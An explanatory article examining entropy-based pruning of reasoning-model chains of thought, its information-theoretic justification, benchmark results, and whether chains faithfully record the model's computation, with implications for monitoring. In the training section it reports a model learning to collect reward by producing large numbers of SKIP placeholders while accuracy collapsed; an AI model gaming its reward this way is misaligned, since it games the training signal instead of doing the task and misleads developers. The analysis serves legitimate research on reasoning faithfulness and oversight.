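# Step-level pruning of chain-of-thought: what it shows about which reasoning steps matter

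## What a chain of thought is and what it would mean for it to be a record

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. People first got models to write it by asking them to think step by step. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, learn in training to write it unprompted and at length. The chains that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected on hard mathematics problems for *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training of reasoning models mostly rewards right answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training shapes the chain only indirectly, through what the chain contributes to a rewarded answer. It does not reward a chain for being a true account of how the model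 worked.

In step-level pruning, a researcher splits a finished chain of thought into steps, scores each one, deletes the low scorers and asks the model to answer from what is left. Even if the answer stays the same, the deleted steps may have mattered, and the remaining ones may not show how the model reached its original answer. Both questions depend on what "matter" means, as a very small chain can show.

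A shop has 17 boxes of 24 pens and gives away 58 pens. How many remain? Suppose a model writes four steps and then answers 350:

- S1: multiply, then subtract
- S2: 17 × 24 = 408
- S3: check: 340 + 68 = 408
- S4: 408 − 58 = 350

(The 340 and 68 in S3 are 17 × 20 and 17 × 4.)

### One token at a time

The model produces this text by repeating a single operation. It takes everything written so far, including the question, and runs it through a fixed stack of layers. Out comes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and the operation starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as one function M applied over and over. If x_k is the text after k tokens, then

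x_{k+1} = x_k ⊕ M(x_k),

where ⊕ joins the new token to the end. Each token costs one pass through the layers, so a chain of 4,200 tokens costs 4,200 passes.

During a pass, the layers compute activations, the internal numerical states for each token. A token receives information from earlier tokens through attention. At every layer, token i receives a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each token j up to and including itself. The weight on token j depends on how well j's key vector matches i's query vector. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to and including that token, so they stay the same as the chain grows, and the software can store them. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes this store, the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer, so the model computes new ones only for the newest token.

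When the model generates a later token, it can therefore use the activations stored for earlier words as well as the words themselves, and those activations may contain information that the words don't. By the time the model writes the "4" of 408 in S2, its layers may have computed 340 and 68 and added them, or reached 408 some other way. None of that working appears in S2, but the model can still use it when it writes S4.

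Levy and colleagues point out that the cache adds nothing the model could not recompute from the text. If the cache is cleared, running the same text through the model again produces the same activations. They therefore call the tokens the sole carrier of information from one pass to the next. This is correct for the model, which can rebuild the activations, but a person who reads the chain gets only the words.

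The stored activations for later steps also depend on earlier steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, study how to delete a passage that a model has already processed, and they identify two ways the passage continues to affect later text. New tokens can attend to the passage's own stored states and to the states of everything written after it, which the model computed with the passage in context. Removing only the stored states of S2 therefore leaves its influence in those of S3. Removing that influence completely requires running the shortened text through the model again. A pruning test that supplies the shortened chain as a fresh prompt does this, so it measures the model's behavior in a new run, not in the one that produced the chain.

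Korbak and colleagues note that information in a transformer, the standard design for language models, moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any long enough series of dependent operations must therefore pass through the chain, which serves as a kind of working memory. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much computation can happen without being written down, as the longest sequence of simple operations that can run between one readable point and the next. With L layers, a text of T tokens and activations of width D, this length grows as L(log T + log D). For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the upper bound runs from 4,490 operations in the smallest to 11,662 in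 the largest. A trained model may use far less than the design permits, but these bounds leave plenty of room for multiplying two two-digit numbers, so a model may not need to write S2 at all. A long proof is more likely to need written steps.

The standard design has a fixed stack of layers, but models can be built differently. In September 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which sends activations through layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. With more depth per token, a model can do more work without writing it down.

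### Cutting a chain into steps, and cutting it short

Unlike the pens chain, real chains do not come with their steps marked. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) call the definition of a reasoning step "a non-trivial problem". They also explain that this research relies on open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ because many closed models return only summaries of their chains, so researchers cannot cut the original steps.

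Most studies split a chain into steps at blank lines. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that this rule becomes less reliable when a model separates its thoughts with single line breaks. Another language model can mark the steps instead, but its marks vary between attempts and it may alter the text. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) used three language models as judges to check whether blank lines separate different thoughts in two collections of chains. The judges found a change of thought at 33.5% of the sampled blank lines in one collection and 28% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1% at comparable places inside a step. Steps split at blank lines therefore rarely mix two thoughts, but a single thought often spans several steps.

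The alternative is to cut at every sentence. Bogdan and colleagues prefer this because a paragraph is more likely to combine separate pieces of reasoning. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the same 100 chains had about 112 units each when cut at blank lines and 182 when cut at sentences. So "half the steps" can mean quite different amounts and kinds of text in two studies. If the model had put S2 and S3 in one paragraph, a study that cuts at blank lines would give the multiplication and its check a single score, and keep or delete them together.

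Researchers can also use steps as places to interrupt a model. In early answering, they cut the chain short and make the model answer immediately. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They keep none of the chain, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. After each cut, they prompt the model for an answer and compare it with the one that followed the full chain. The model's accuracy with none of the chain is the no-reasoning floor.

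*Drop the Act* (2026) compares the forced answers with the correct answer instead. If F(x, y_{1:t}) is the forced answer to question x after the first t steps of chain y, and a* is the correct answer, the commitment point is

c = min{t : F(x, y_{1:t}) = a*}.

In the pens chain, a model that fails when stopped after S1 but gives 350 when stopped after S2 has its commitment point at S2. *Drop the Act* calls every later step performative. That word is stronger than the procedure warrants, because a correct forced answer shows only that the model could produce 350 by then when told to stop. In the uninterrupted run, it may still have taken the number from S4. The paper distinguishes the timing of the answer from its cause.

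### Four questions about one step

Someone who asks whether S2 or S3 mattered could be asking any of four things.

Whether a step was predictable depends on the probabilities the model gave to its tokens as it wrote them. Step entropy, a score used for pruning, measures the model's uncertainty over a step, so it is direct evidence of how predictable the step was.

Whether a reader of the chain needs a step depends on the reader's purpose. The reader may be a person, or a model that receives the chain as a prompt. S4 alone is enough for someone who only wants the number, but someone who doubts the multiplication will want S3.

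A step can come before the answer in the original run without having caused it. Lanham and colleagues make this point about whole chains, noting that a model writes its reasoning before its answer but that this order "does not imply a causal one". *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise distinguishes a chain that contains the information needed for the answer from one the model relies on. For example, a model might write four correct steps but take its answer straight from the question.

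Lanham and colleagues adopt a definition on which faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A step can cause an answer without accurately representing that process. Levy and colleagues imagine a person whose memory resets every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard, where they may add one word before each reset. The board must hold whatever the person needs to continue, but it need not show how they worked out each word, and they may use abbreviations that an onlooker misreads. In the paper's terms, the writing is a state that lets the next stretch of work go ahead, rather than a log of the work already done.

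Suppose someone could see inside the run that produced the pens chain and found the following. After S1, the model gave every token in S2 a probability close to 1. At the start of S3, it was about equally likely to check or to go straight on to the subtraction. It copied the 408 in S3 from S2 without doing any addition. S4 also took its 408 from S2 and would have come out the same without S3.

| Question | S2: 17 × 24 = 408 | S3: check: 340 + 68 = 408 |
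| --- | --- | --- |
| Was it predictable? | Yes | No, because the model might have skipped the check |
| Does a reader need it? | No, since 408 also appears in S3 and S4 | Only a reader who wants to see the product worked out |
| Did it cause the answer? | Yes | No |
| Does it describe the computation? | In part: the model reached 408 here, by means the text omits | No, since the model checked nothing |

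A score that favours unpredictable steps would keep S3 and delete S2, the one that did the work.

But the same four lines could come from a different run. Suppose the 408 in S2 was little better than a guess, the model added 340 and 68 while writing S3, and S4 took its number from S3. In this run, S3 caused the answer and describes a real calculation. Because the text is identical in both runs, reading it can't show whether a step caused the answer or describes a real calculation. Finding out requires intervening on the model or examining its activations.

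A chain of thought could be a record without listing every operation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask that it identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined. They break this into four requirements: changing a step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning, the chain should disclose every critical factor, and the reasoning should be sound. Soundness fits awkwardly with the others, because a model can report bad reasoning accurately or, as in the first pens run, write flawless arithmetic that describes nothing it did. The paper is also inconsistent about soundness, first saying it is not strictly required and then listing all four requirements as jointly necessary.

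Disclosure is harder to judge because some omission is unavoidable. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that explanations in ordinary language compress the process they describe, and that leaving out an influence is a different failing from misdescribing the process. By that standard, S2 is incomplete in both runs, which is forgivable, but S3 is false in the first run.

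This matters because people use chains of thought for different purposes. Developers pay for every token, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, prune chains because long ones add delay and expense. For that purpose, a step is dispensable if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Other people read chains to understand a model or to oversee it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it is now typical for one AI agent to review another's actions along with its reasoning text. Some research also relies on chains being accurate. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and in 217 of them the method or the safety case depended on the chain reflecting what the model computed.

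If the developer deletes S3 from the pens chain, they save a few tokens and still get 350. Anyone who reads the shortened chain will conclude that the model multiplied, subtracted and never checked. That is a more accurate account of the first run than the original chain gave, but it omits the step that produced the answer in the second run.

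## How step entropy scores and prunes a chain

Li and colleagues' method would shorten the pens chain by deleting the steps the model was most certain about when writing them. They observe that people working on a hard problem tend to record the milestones and leave out whatever seemed obvious. They suppose that the obvious parts of a model's chain are the parts it could predict, so their method measures how predictable each step was and deletes the most predictable 80%.

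### Scoring a step

The entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, taken over its whole vocabulary V, measures how uncertain it is at that point:

H(t_{i,j} | c_{i,j}) = −Σ_{w∈V} p(w | c_{i,j}) log₂ p(w | c_{i,j})

Here t_{i,j} is the jth token of step i, and c_{i,j} is all the text before it, including the question. If one candidate has a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely candidates give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

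Step entropy can rate a surprising turn as predictable because the formula uses the probabilities of all the candidates, regardless of which one the software picks. If the model gives one candidate a 99% probability and another 1%, the entropy is 0.081 bits, even in the rare run where the software picks the unlikely candidate and the reasoning changes direction.

To score a whole step of M_i tokens, Li and colleagues add up the entropies of its tokens:

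H(S_i | S_{<i}) = Σ_{j=1}^{M_i} H(t_{i,j} | c_{i,j})

S_{<i} stands for the steps before S_i. The paper also defines a length-normalised version, which divides this sum by M_i, because a long step can reach a high total through many small uncertainties.

The pens chain shows how the two versions can give different results. Suppose the first token of S1 has four equally likely candidates, and the first tokens of S3 and S4 each have two equally likely candidates. For every other token, the model gives one candidate 99% and another 1%.

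| Step | Tokens | Sum (bits) | Average (bits per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1: multiply, then subtract | 4 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| S2: 17 × 24 = 408 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| S3: check: 340 + 68 = 408 | 7 | 1.48 | 0.21 |
| S4: 408 − 58 = 350 | 5 | 1.32 | 0.26 |

Deleting half the steps by their sums removes S2 and S4 and keeps the check. Deleting half by their averages removes S2 and S3 and keeps the final subtraction. Deleting 80% of the four steps means removing about three, and either method then leaves only "multiply, then subtract", which contains no numbers. If the model still answers 350, it must have done the arithmetic after reading the shortened chain, and it could perhaps have done the same with no chain.

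### From scores to a shortened chain

Li and colleagues let a model write its full chain, then split it into steps at blank lines and score each step by its entropy. They replace the 80% of steps that score lowest with a SKIP placeholder. They then put the question and the shortened chain into a new prompt, followed by the marker that ends the model's thinking, and the model writes its answer.

This procedure saves no computation by itself, since the model has to write the whole chain before anyone can score it. Its immediate use is to test which steps the model can do without. The savings have to come later, from training a model to write shorter chains.

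The paper is unclear about which score the experiments used. It recommends the length-normalised version to correct for step length, but its pruning procedure cites the formula for the sum. The results fit the sum better. When the researchers pruned 80% of the steps from one model's chains on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chains lost only 29.7% of their tokens. Ignoring the placeholders, the deleted steps must have been about a tenth as long as the kept ones on average. A sum produces this pattern almost automatically, because short steps have fewer token entropies to add. An average doesn't inherently give short steps lower scores, though it could still produce the pattern if those steps were also more predictable.

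### What the entropy bound proves

Li and colleagues support the method with a lemma that connects a step's entropy to the information it carries about the answer. Let A be the answer and R all the steps of the chain except S_j. The conditional mutual information I(S_j; A | R) is the average number of bits by which learning S_j reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already has R. The lemma states that this can't exceed the step's entropy:

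I(S_j; A | R) ≤ H(S_j | S_{<j})

The proof takes three lines, with the question given throughout:

1. I(S_j; A | R) = H(S_j | R) − H(S_j | R, A)
2. H(S_j | R) − H(S_j | R, A) ≤ H(S_j | R)
3. H(S_j | R) ≤ H(S_j | S_{<j})

Line 1 is the definition of conditional mutual information, which is symmetric, so knowing S_j reduces uncertainty about A by as much as knowing A reduces uncertainty about S_j. Line 2 drops an entropy term, which is never negative for a discrete variable. Line 3 holds because R contains the later steps as well as all the earlier steps S_{<j}, and extra information never raises entropy on average. Combining the lines gives the lemma.

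Pruning removes many steps at once, so Li and colleagues extend the result to any set of steps. The information the set carries about the answer, given the steps outside it, is at most the sum of the entropies of its steps. The proof is the same except that line 2 leaves the joint entropy of the set, which splits into one term per step. Each term is conditional on everything before that step, and possibly more, so line 3 applies to each.

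The lemma is sound, but it supports much less than the method needs because it gives only an upper bound on how informative a step can be. A step with entropy close to zero can add almost nothing to what the other steps already reveal about the answer, but a step with high entropy isn't necessarily informative. For example, if the model is equally likely to open S3 with "check", "verify", "confirm" or "test", that choice adds 2 bits of entropy but has no bearing on how many pens remain. Keeping the high-entropy steps is therefore a guess that the lemma doesn't justify.

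The entropy in the lemma is also an average over all the chains the model might have written, while the score comes from one chain. The two are equal only on average, though the paper writes them as equal. Suppose a step opens with either "So" or "Check", each with probability one half. After "So" the rest of the step is certain, and after "Check" it contains 4 more bits of uncertainty. The step scores 1 bit in half the runs and 5 bits in the other half, and the lemma's bound is the average, 3 bits. A score of 1 bit in a single run therefore doesn't show that the step carries at most 1 bit.

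Dividing a step's entropy by its length gives a score that no longer tracks the lemma's bound. A step of 40 tokens at 0.1 bits each scores 0.1 but can carry up to 4 bits about the answer under the lemma. A step of two tokens at 1 bit each scores 1 and can carry at most 2 bits. Ranking by averages would delete the first step before the second, although the first has the higher bound. If the experiments did use averages, the lemma has no bearing on which steps were removed.

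The lemma also conditions on R, which includes the steps after S_j, and later steps often repeat earlier results. Someone who has S3 and S4 of the pens chain learns nothing about the answer from S2, even if the model worked out the product in S2. The lemma concerns what an ideal reader could infer from the remaining text, but even a perfectly predictable calculation can save a real model some work.

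For a long chain, the version of the theorem for sets of steps gives no useful limit. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so no set of steps can carry more than log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, of information about an answer. Suppose a chain has 144 steps, the average length in sentences that Bogdan and colleagues found, and 115 of them are deleted. If each deleted step has 0.40 bits of entropy, as S2 does in the table above, the theorem limits their joint information about the answer to 46 bits, which is well above the 10-bit maximum. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the deleted steps together contained all the chain's information about the answer, and the case for pruning has to rest on experiments.

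### Where the 80% comes from

Li and colleagues chose the threshold by testing on 50 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They used DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on text written by its larger R1 model. They pruned between 10% and 100% of each chain's steps, removing the lowest-entropy steps first, the highest-entropy steps first, or steps at random.

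Pruning the lowest-entropy steps first kept accuracy at the full chain's level until 80% of the steps were gone. Accuracy then fell towards the level the model reached with every step removed. Pruning the high-entropy steps first lowered accuracy immediately, and random pruning also did worse than low-entropy pruning.

The three treatments in this contrast removed different amounts of text. The 80% of steps with the lowest entropy held about 40% of the tokens, so pruning them left about 60%. Pruning a random 80% of steps leaves about 20% of the tokens on average, so the model had roughly three times as much text after low-entropy pruning as after random pruning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which scores sentences by average entropy, finds no advantage over random deletion when both leave the same number of tokens.

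Fifty problems is also a small sample for locating a threshold. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so the curve could look flat up to 80% even if accuracy had fallen by several points. Li and colleagues chose the placeholder after comparing it with deleting the steps outright. They report that the placeholder works better when most of the chain is removed, perhaps because it shows the model that something is missing.

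Li and colleagues also tried removing individual low-entropy tokens throughout the chain. Accuracy fell sharply once they had removed 20% of the tokens, whereas step pruning preserved accuracy with 40% removed. They conclude that the step is the right unit to cut, since removing scattered words can leave an important step unreadable. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether entropy picks out the right sentences to remove.

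### Gains and losses

The main experiments prune 80% of the steps for four models: R1-7B, the larger R1-14B, and two reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team, Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B. GSM8K consists of school word problems much like the one about the pens. MATH-500 has 500 harder problems, and each year's AIME has 30. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the full chain, the accuracy with the pruned chain and the share of tokens pruned.

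| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B | 78.54% → 80.82% (1.3%) | 88.17% → 88.17% (29.7%) | 63.33% → 56.67% (36.3%) | 35.71% → 35.71% (37.0%) |
| R1-14B | 82.64% → 84.00% (1.9%) | 84.37% → 82.16% (30.6%) | 65.52% → 58.62% (43.5%) | 58.62% → 51.72% (39.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.46% → 94.39% (16.2%) | 91.37% → 91.13% (27.0%) | 79.31% → 81.48% (44.9%) | 76.92% → 76.00% (41.1%) |
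| QwQ-32B | 94.09% → 93.56% (17.7%) | 92.35% → 91.75% (33.2%) | 79.13% → 74.07% (55.1%) | 66.67% → 65.52% (43.4%) |

Pruning 80% of steps left more than half the text in 15 of these 16 cases, all except QwQ-32B on AIME 2024. At the other extreme, pruning shortened R1-7B's chains on GSM8K from an average of 298 tokens to 294. With so little removed, it is hard to credit pruning with the rise in accuracy from 78.54% to 80.82%. Another table in the paper lists the accuracy with the full chain as 80.36%, which would make the rise less than half a percentage point.

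Accuracy fell in eleven of the sixteen comparisons, stayed level in two and rose in three. Two of the rises were by the R1 models on GSM8K, where pruning removed less than 2% of the text. The third, Qwen3-8B's rise from 79.31% to 81.48% on AIME 2024, looks like an effect of the scoring. The token totals show that the model wrote 30 chains, one per problem, but the two percentages equal 23 out of 29 and 22 out of 27. If the researchers left some responses out of the scoring, perhaps because they could find no final answer in them, then Qwen3-8B solved one problem fewer with the pruned chains, and its accuracy rose only because they scored fewer problems.

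The AIME losses are just as uncertain. R1-7B's drop from 63.33% to 56.67% on AIME 2024 means it solved 17 problems instead of 19, which could easily be luck. R1-14B also lost two problems on each of the two contests. These results are too weak to show whether pruning harms a model on hard problems.

In a much larger run, Li and colleagues pruned R1-7B's chains for about 130,000 problems, mainly to produce training data. Accuracy fell from 63.74% to 62.17% on the 40,000 problems from DeepScaleR and from 48.39% to 47.31% on the 90,000 from OpenR1-Math, for a total of about 1,600 fewer correct answers. These losses are real, because chance accounts for only a few tenths of a point with this many problems. Li and colleagues describe the accuracies as almost identical. In their abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, they write that pruning works "without significant degradation", whereas another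 version of the abstract has "minor degradation". The second wording is more accurate because the loss is small but consistent.

### How much did the chain help in the first place?

Retaining nearly all of the accuracy is impressive only if the model needed its chain. The no-reasoning floor supplies the missing comparison. If a model scores F with its full chain, P with the pruned chain and N with none, the share of the chain's benefit that survives pruning is

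(P − N) / (F − N).

Li and colleagues report such a floor for QwQ-32B on both the mathematics tests and two subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Test | Full chain | 80% pruned | 90% pruned | No chain | Benefit kept at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 94.09% | 93.56% | 93.56% | 93.86% | None |
| MATH-500 | 92.35% | 91.75% | 90.95% | 88.53% | 84% |
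| AIME 2024 | 79.13% | 74.07% | 70.37% | 62.07% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 65.52% | 66.67% | 56.67% | 89% |
| College medicine | 86.13% | 84.97% | 84.97% | 84.30% | 37% |
| High school history | 92.83% | 92.83% | 92.83% | 91.14% | All |

On GSM8K, the whole chain raises accuracy by 0.23 percentage points over no chain, or three of the 1,319 problems. QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the pruned chain than with none. Deleting any steps would hardly change accuracy on this test, so the result is no evidence of how well the method selects steps. The history result is also weak, because pruning removed just 1.2% of the text.

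AIME 2024 is more informative because the full chain raises accuracy by 17 points, from 62.07% with no chain to 79.13%. The pruned chain reaches 74.07%, which keeps 12 of those points, or 70%. However, this share depends on how unscored responses are counted. The 74.07% corresponds to 20 out of 27 problems and the 62.07% to 18 out of 29. The 79.13% fits no fraction of 30 or fewer problems and is probably a typo for 79.31%, or 23 out of 29. If every unscored response counted as wrong, the model would have solved 23 problems with the full chain, 20 with the pruned chain and 18 with no chain. The pruned chain would then have kept two of the five extra solutions, or 40%.

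The best results for pruning come from R1-7B on the MMLU subjects, where the score without a chain is much lower. On college medicine, the model scored 61.73% with the full chain, 62.34% with the pruned chain and 52.46% with no chain. On high school history, the scores were 61.74%, 64.32% and 47.82%. R1-7B therefore benefited from having a chain, and it kept the whole benefit after 80% of the steps were removed. Those steps made up only 18.6% of the text in medicine and 7.1% in history. These results show that a model can do without a modest amount of predictable text spread over many short steps, which is useful to know but less surprising than removing 80% of the steps sounds.

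The floor needs care because it is hard to stop a reasoning model from reasoning. For their no-thinking mode, Li and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025). Ma and colleagues fill the part of the response reserved for thinking with a sentence saying that the thinking is finished. The model then skips to its solution but still writes it out step by step. In their tests on R1-32B, this mode used 2 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than normal thinking, so the model still wrote about a fifth to a half as much.

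In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied the same technique to QwQ-32B on AIME 2024. The model's average output fell from 14,142 tokens to 7,980, and its accuracy fell from 73.33% to 46.67%. Qwen3-32B, which was trained to answer without thinking, averaged only 2,511 tokens, and its accuracy fell much further, from 81.33% to 25.33%. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not make a model such as QwQ-32B skip its reasoning.

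A floor of this kind therefore measures what a model can do with shorter, less exploratory reasoning. With no visible reasoning, accuracy would probably be lower still, so the full chain would add more accuracy and pruning could look better. If the 46.67% that Wang and colleagues measured replaced the 62.07% in the table, the pruned chain would keep 84% of the benefit on AIME 2024, although the two groups ran the model under different conditions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

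The same difficulty affects the pruned runs. After the thinking section, models of this type usually write out a solution before stating the answer, and a model given a pruned chain can redo the missing steps there. The paper's token counts cover only the thinking section, so they exclude any such repairs. For the pens problem, a model that received only "multiply, then subtract" could write 17 × 24 = 408 in its solution and subtract 58, and its correct answer would be counted as if S2 had not been needed. A strict limit on the length of the answer, such as the 64 tokens allowed in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*, would rule this out.

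### Training a model to skip

To get actual savings from the method, Li and colleagues train R1-7B to write shortened chains itself. They start with the 130,000 pruned chains, discard those whose text exceeds 4,096 tokens, and train the model to imitate the remaining 70,000, placeholders included. They then train it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems. The model earns 2 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for skipping a large share of its steps. It loses a point if it writes more than 100 placeholders and another if its response exceeds 3,500 tokens.

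The penalties were essential. With only the rewards for correctness and skipping, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.17% to 51.00% and the chains grew 10.2% longer. The model had learned to collect the reward by producing large numbers of placeholders. With all four terms in place, the trained model used 35% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and scored 85.00%. On AIME 2024 it used 57% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 63.33% to 57.14%. On AIME 2025 it used 41% fewer, and accuracy fell from 35.71% to 33.33%. On GSM8K it used 44% fewer with about the same accuracy.

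Skipping a step while writing the chain is a harder test than pruning it afterwards. When a researcher deletes S2 from a finished pens chain, S4 still contains the 408 that the model wrote with S2 in view. A model that writes a placeholder instead of S2 has to reach 408 without it. On MATH-500, R1-7B lost no accuracy when the researchers pruned its finished chains, but it lost about three points when it learned to skip steps. Some of that loss may come from the training itself. For example, the 4,096-token limit excluded chains as long as those R1-7B writes on the AIME, which average more than 10,000 tokens even after pruning.

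Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 80% threshold may not carry over to other models, and that they have tested little besides mathematics and a few kinds of factual question. They also note that splitting the chain by sentence or by clause could change both the entropies and the results. This matters more if the experiments ranked steps by their summed entropies, because the way the chain is split would then strongly affect which steps are kept by changing their lengths.

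## Whether entropy picks better steps than chance

If a shortened chain still leads to the right answer, entropy may not deserve the credit, because deleting random steps might have worked just as well if the chain contained unneeded text. Li and colleagues tried random deletion in their 50-problem trial, but the random deletions removed more text than the entropy-based ones. In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026), Candussio, Scalena and colleagues made the comparison at equal length and found no reliable advantage for entropy.

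### A comparison at equal length

Candussio and colleagues tested six open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 4 26B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. The questions came from the 2024–2026 AIME contests, MATH-500, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Each model wrote eight chains per question. The researchers discarded any chain that hadn't ended within 16,384 tokens.

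They split the chains into sentences and scored each sentence by the average entropy of its tokens. A rule for ranking sentences, which they call a selector, then added sentences until it reached a fixed token budget, between 1% and 90% of the original chain. They put the chosen sentences in their original order in a new prompt, followed by "Therefore, the answer is". The model could then generate at most 64 tokens, too few to redo much reasoning.

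The selectors here are named for the steps they keep. Li and colleagues describe their method as pruning low-entropy steps, so it corresponds to the "high-entropy" selector.

To compare selectors over all budgets, Candussio and colleagues divide the accuracy with a share r of the tokens by the accuracy with the full chain, then take the area under the resulting curve:

AUC = ∫ [accuracy(r) / accuracy(full)] dr

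This is roughly the average share of full-chain accuracy that a selector keeps. A difference of 0.08 means that one selector keeps about eight percentage points more of that accuracy than another, averaged over the budgets. The table's high- and low-entropy columns give the difference from random choice.

| Model | AIME 2025: random | Keep high | Keep low | ZebraLogic: random | Keep high | Keep low |
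| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.080 | −0.001 | 0.950 | −0.007 | −0.045 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | −0.064 | +0.011 | 0.951 | −0.001 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.777 | −0.082 | −0.001 | 0.936 | −0.018 | −0.016 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.914 | −0.056 | −0.124 | 0.973 | −0.013 | −0.022 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.060 | −0.129 | 0.876 | −0.052 | −0.026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.082 | −0.023 | 0.888 | −0.027 | +0.016 |

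Keeping the high-entropy sentences did worse than random choice for every model on both tests. It also did worse in all 18 comparisons on the three AIME contests. Across all 36 model-test pairs, it beat random choice by 0.01 or more in only three: Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 (by 0.03) and the two gpt-oss models on GPQA-Diamond (by 0.01 and 0.02). Keeping the low-entropy sentences is no better as a general rule. It gained a little for the Qwen models on most of the AIME contests but lost heavily for gpt-oss-20b.

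On AIME 2025, the high-entropy selector trailed random choice mostly at short lengths. The gap was 0.11 to 0.18 with no more than 30% of the tokens kept, but the areas imply an average gap of only about 0.02 to 0.05 at longer lengths. Li and colleagues' pruning operates at those longer lengths, since it usually leaves more than half the text. Their pruning can therefore preserve accuracy, as they report, even if choosing steps by entropy isn't the reason.

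The small deficits on ZebraLogic are harder to interpret. With at most 30% of the text, chosen at random, the models still averaged 66% to 91% of their full accuracy. If they could solve many of these puzzles with hardly any of the chain, the choice of steps would have made little difference. The area measure doesn't subtract the accuracy models reach without reasoning, so it can't show whether this is why the deficits are small.

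The margins are also less certain than three decimal places imply. Candussio and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling individual chains, but eight chains on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, and an AIME contest has only 30 problems. The true margins of error must therefore be wider than their method gives. Dropping unfinished chains also biases the sample towards easier problems. But neither weakness obviously favours random choice, and the AIME result has the same direction in all six models.

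On the AIME contests, Gemma 4 E4B did better than with random selection, by 0.05 to 0.16, when the selector kept the sentences with the largest share of digits. On ZebraLogic, the same rule did worse than chance for every model. Other ways of scoring steps may prove more dependable. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) tests a measure of each step's usefulness in context and reports token reductions of 31% to 53% that trivial pruning doesn't explain.

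### Why Li and colleagues saw an advantage

Li and colleagues deleted the same share of steps with each method, but at 80%, random deletion left the model about a third as much text as deletion by entropy did.

The published curves allow a rough test of whether this difference in length is enough to explain the result. If only the amount of text matters, accuracy should start to fall at the same token count no matter which steps are removed first.

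| Deleted first | Steps gone when accuracy starts to fall | Tokens gone by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest entropy | 80% | About 40% |
| Random | 40% | About 40%, on average |
| Highest entropy | A small fraction | Unknown, but the top 20% of steps hold about 60% |

The low-entropy and random curves start to fall at about the same length. Length could also explain why the high-entropy curve falls early, because deleting a fifth of the steps in that order removes more than half the text. This explanation is an inference, since Li and colleagues don't give token counts for their random deletions. The sample of 50 problems is too small to rule out a modest benefit from choosing steps by entropy.

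After they deleted more than 40% of the steps, starting with those highest in entropy, accuracy fell below the level the model reached with no chain. Removing steps should at worst bring accuracy down to that level. The short, predictable steps that remained may have misled the model, or the extra drop may be random variation. At most, this result shows that a chain reduced to those steps is harmful, not that entropy is better than random selection at choosing which steps to keep.

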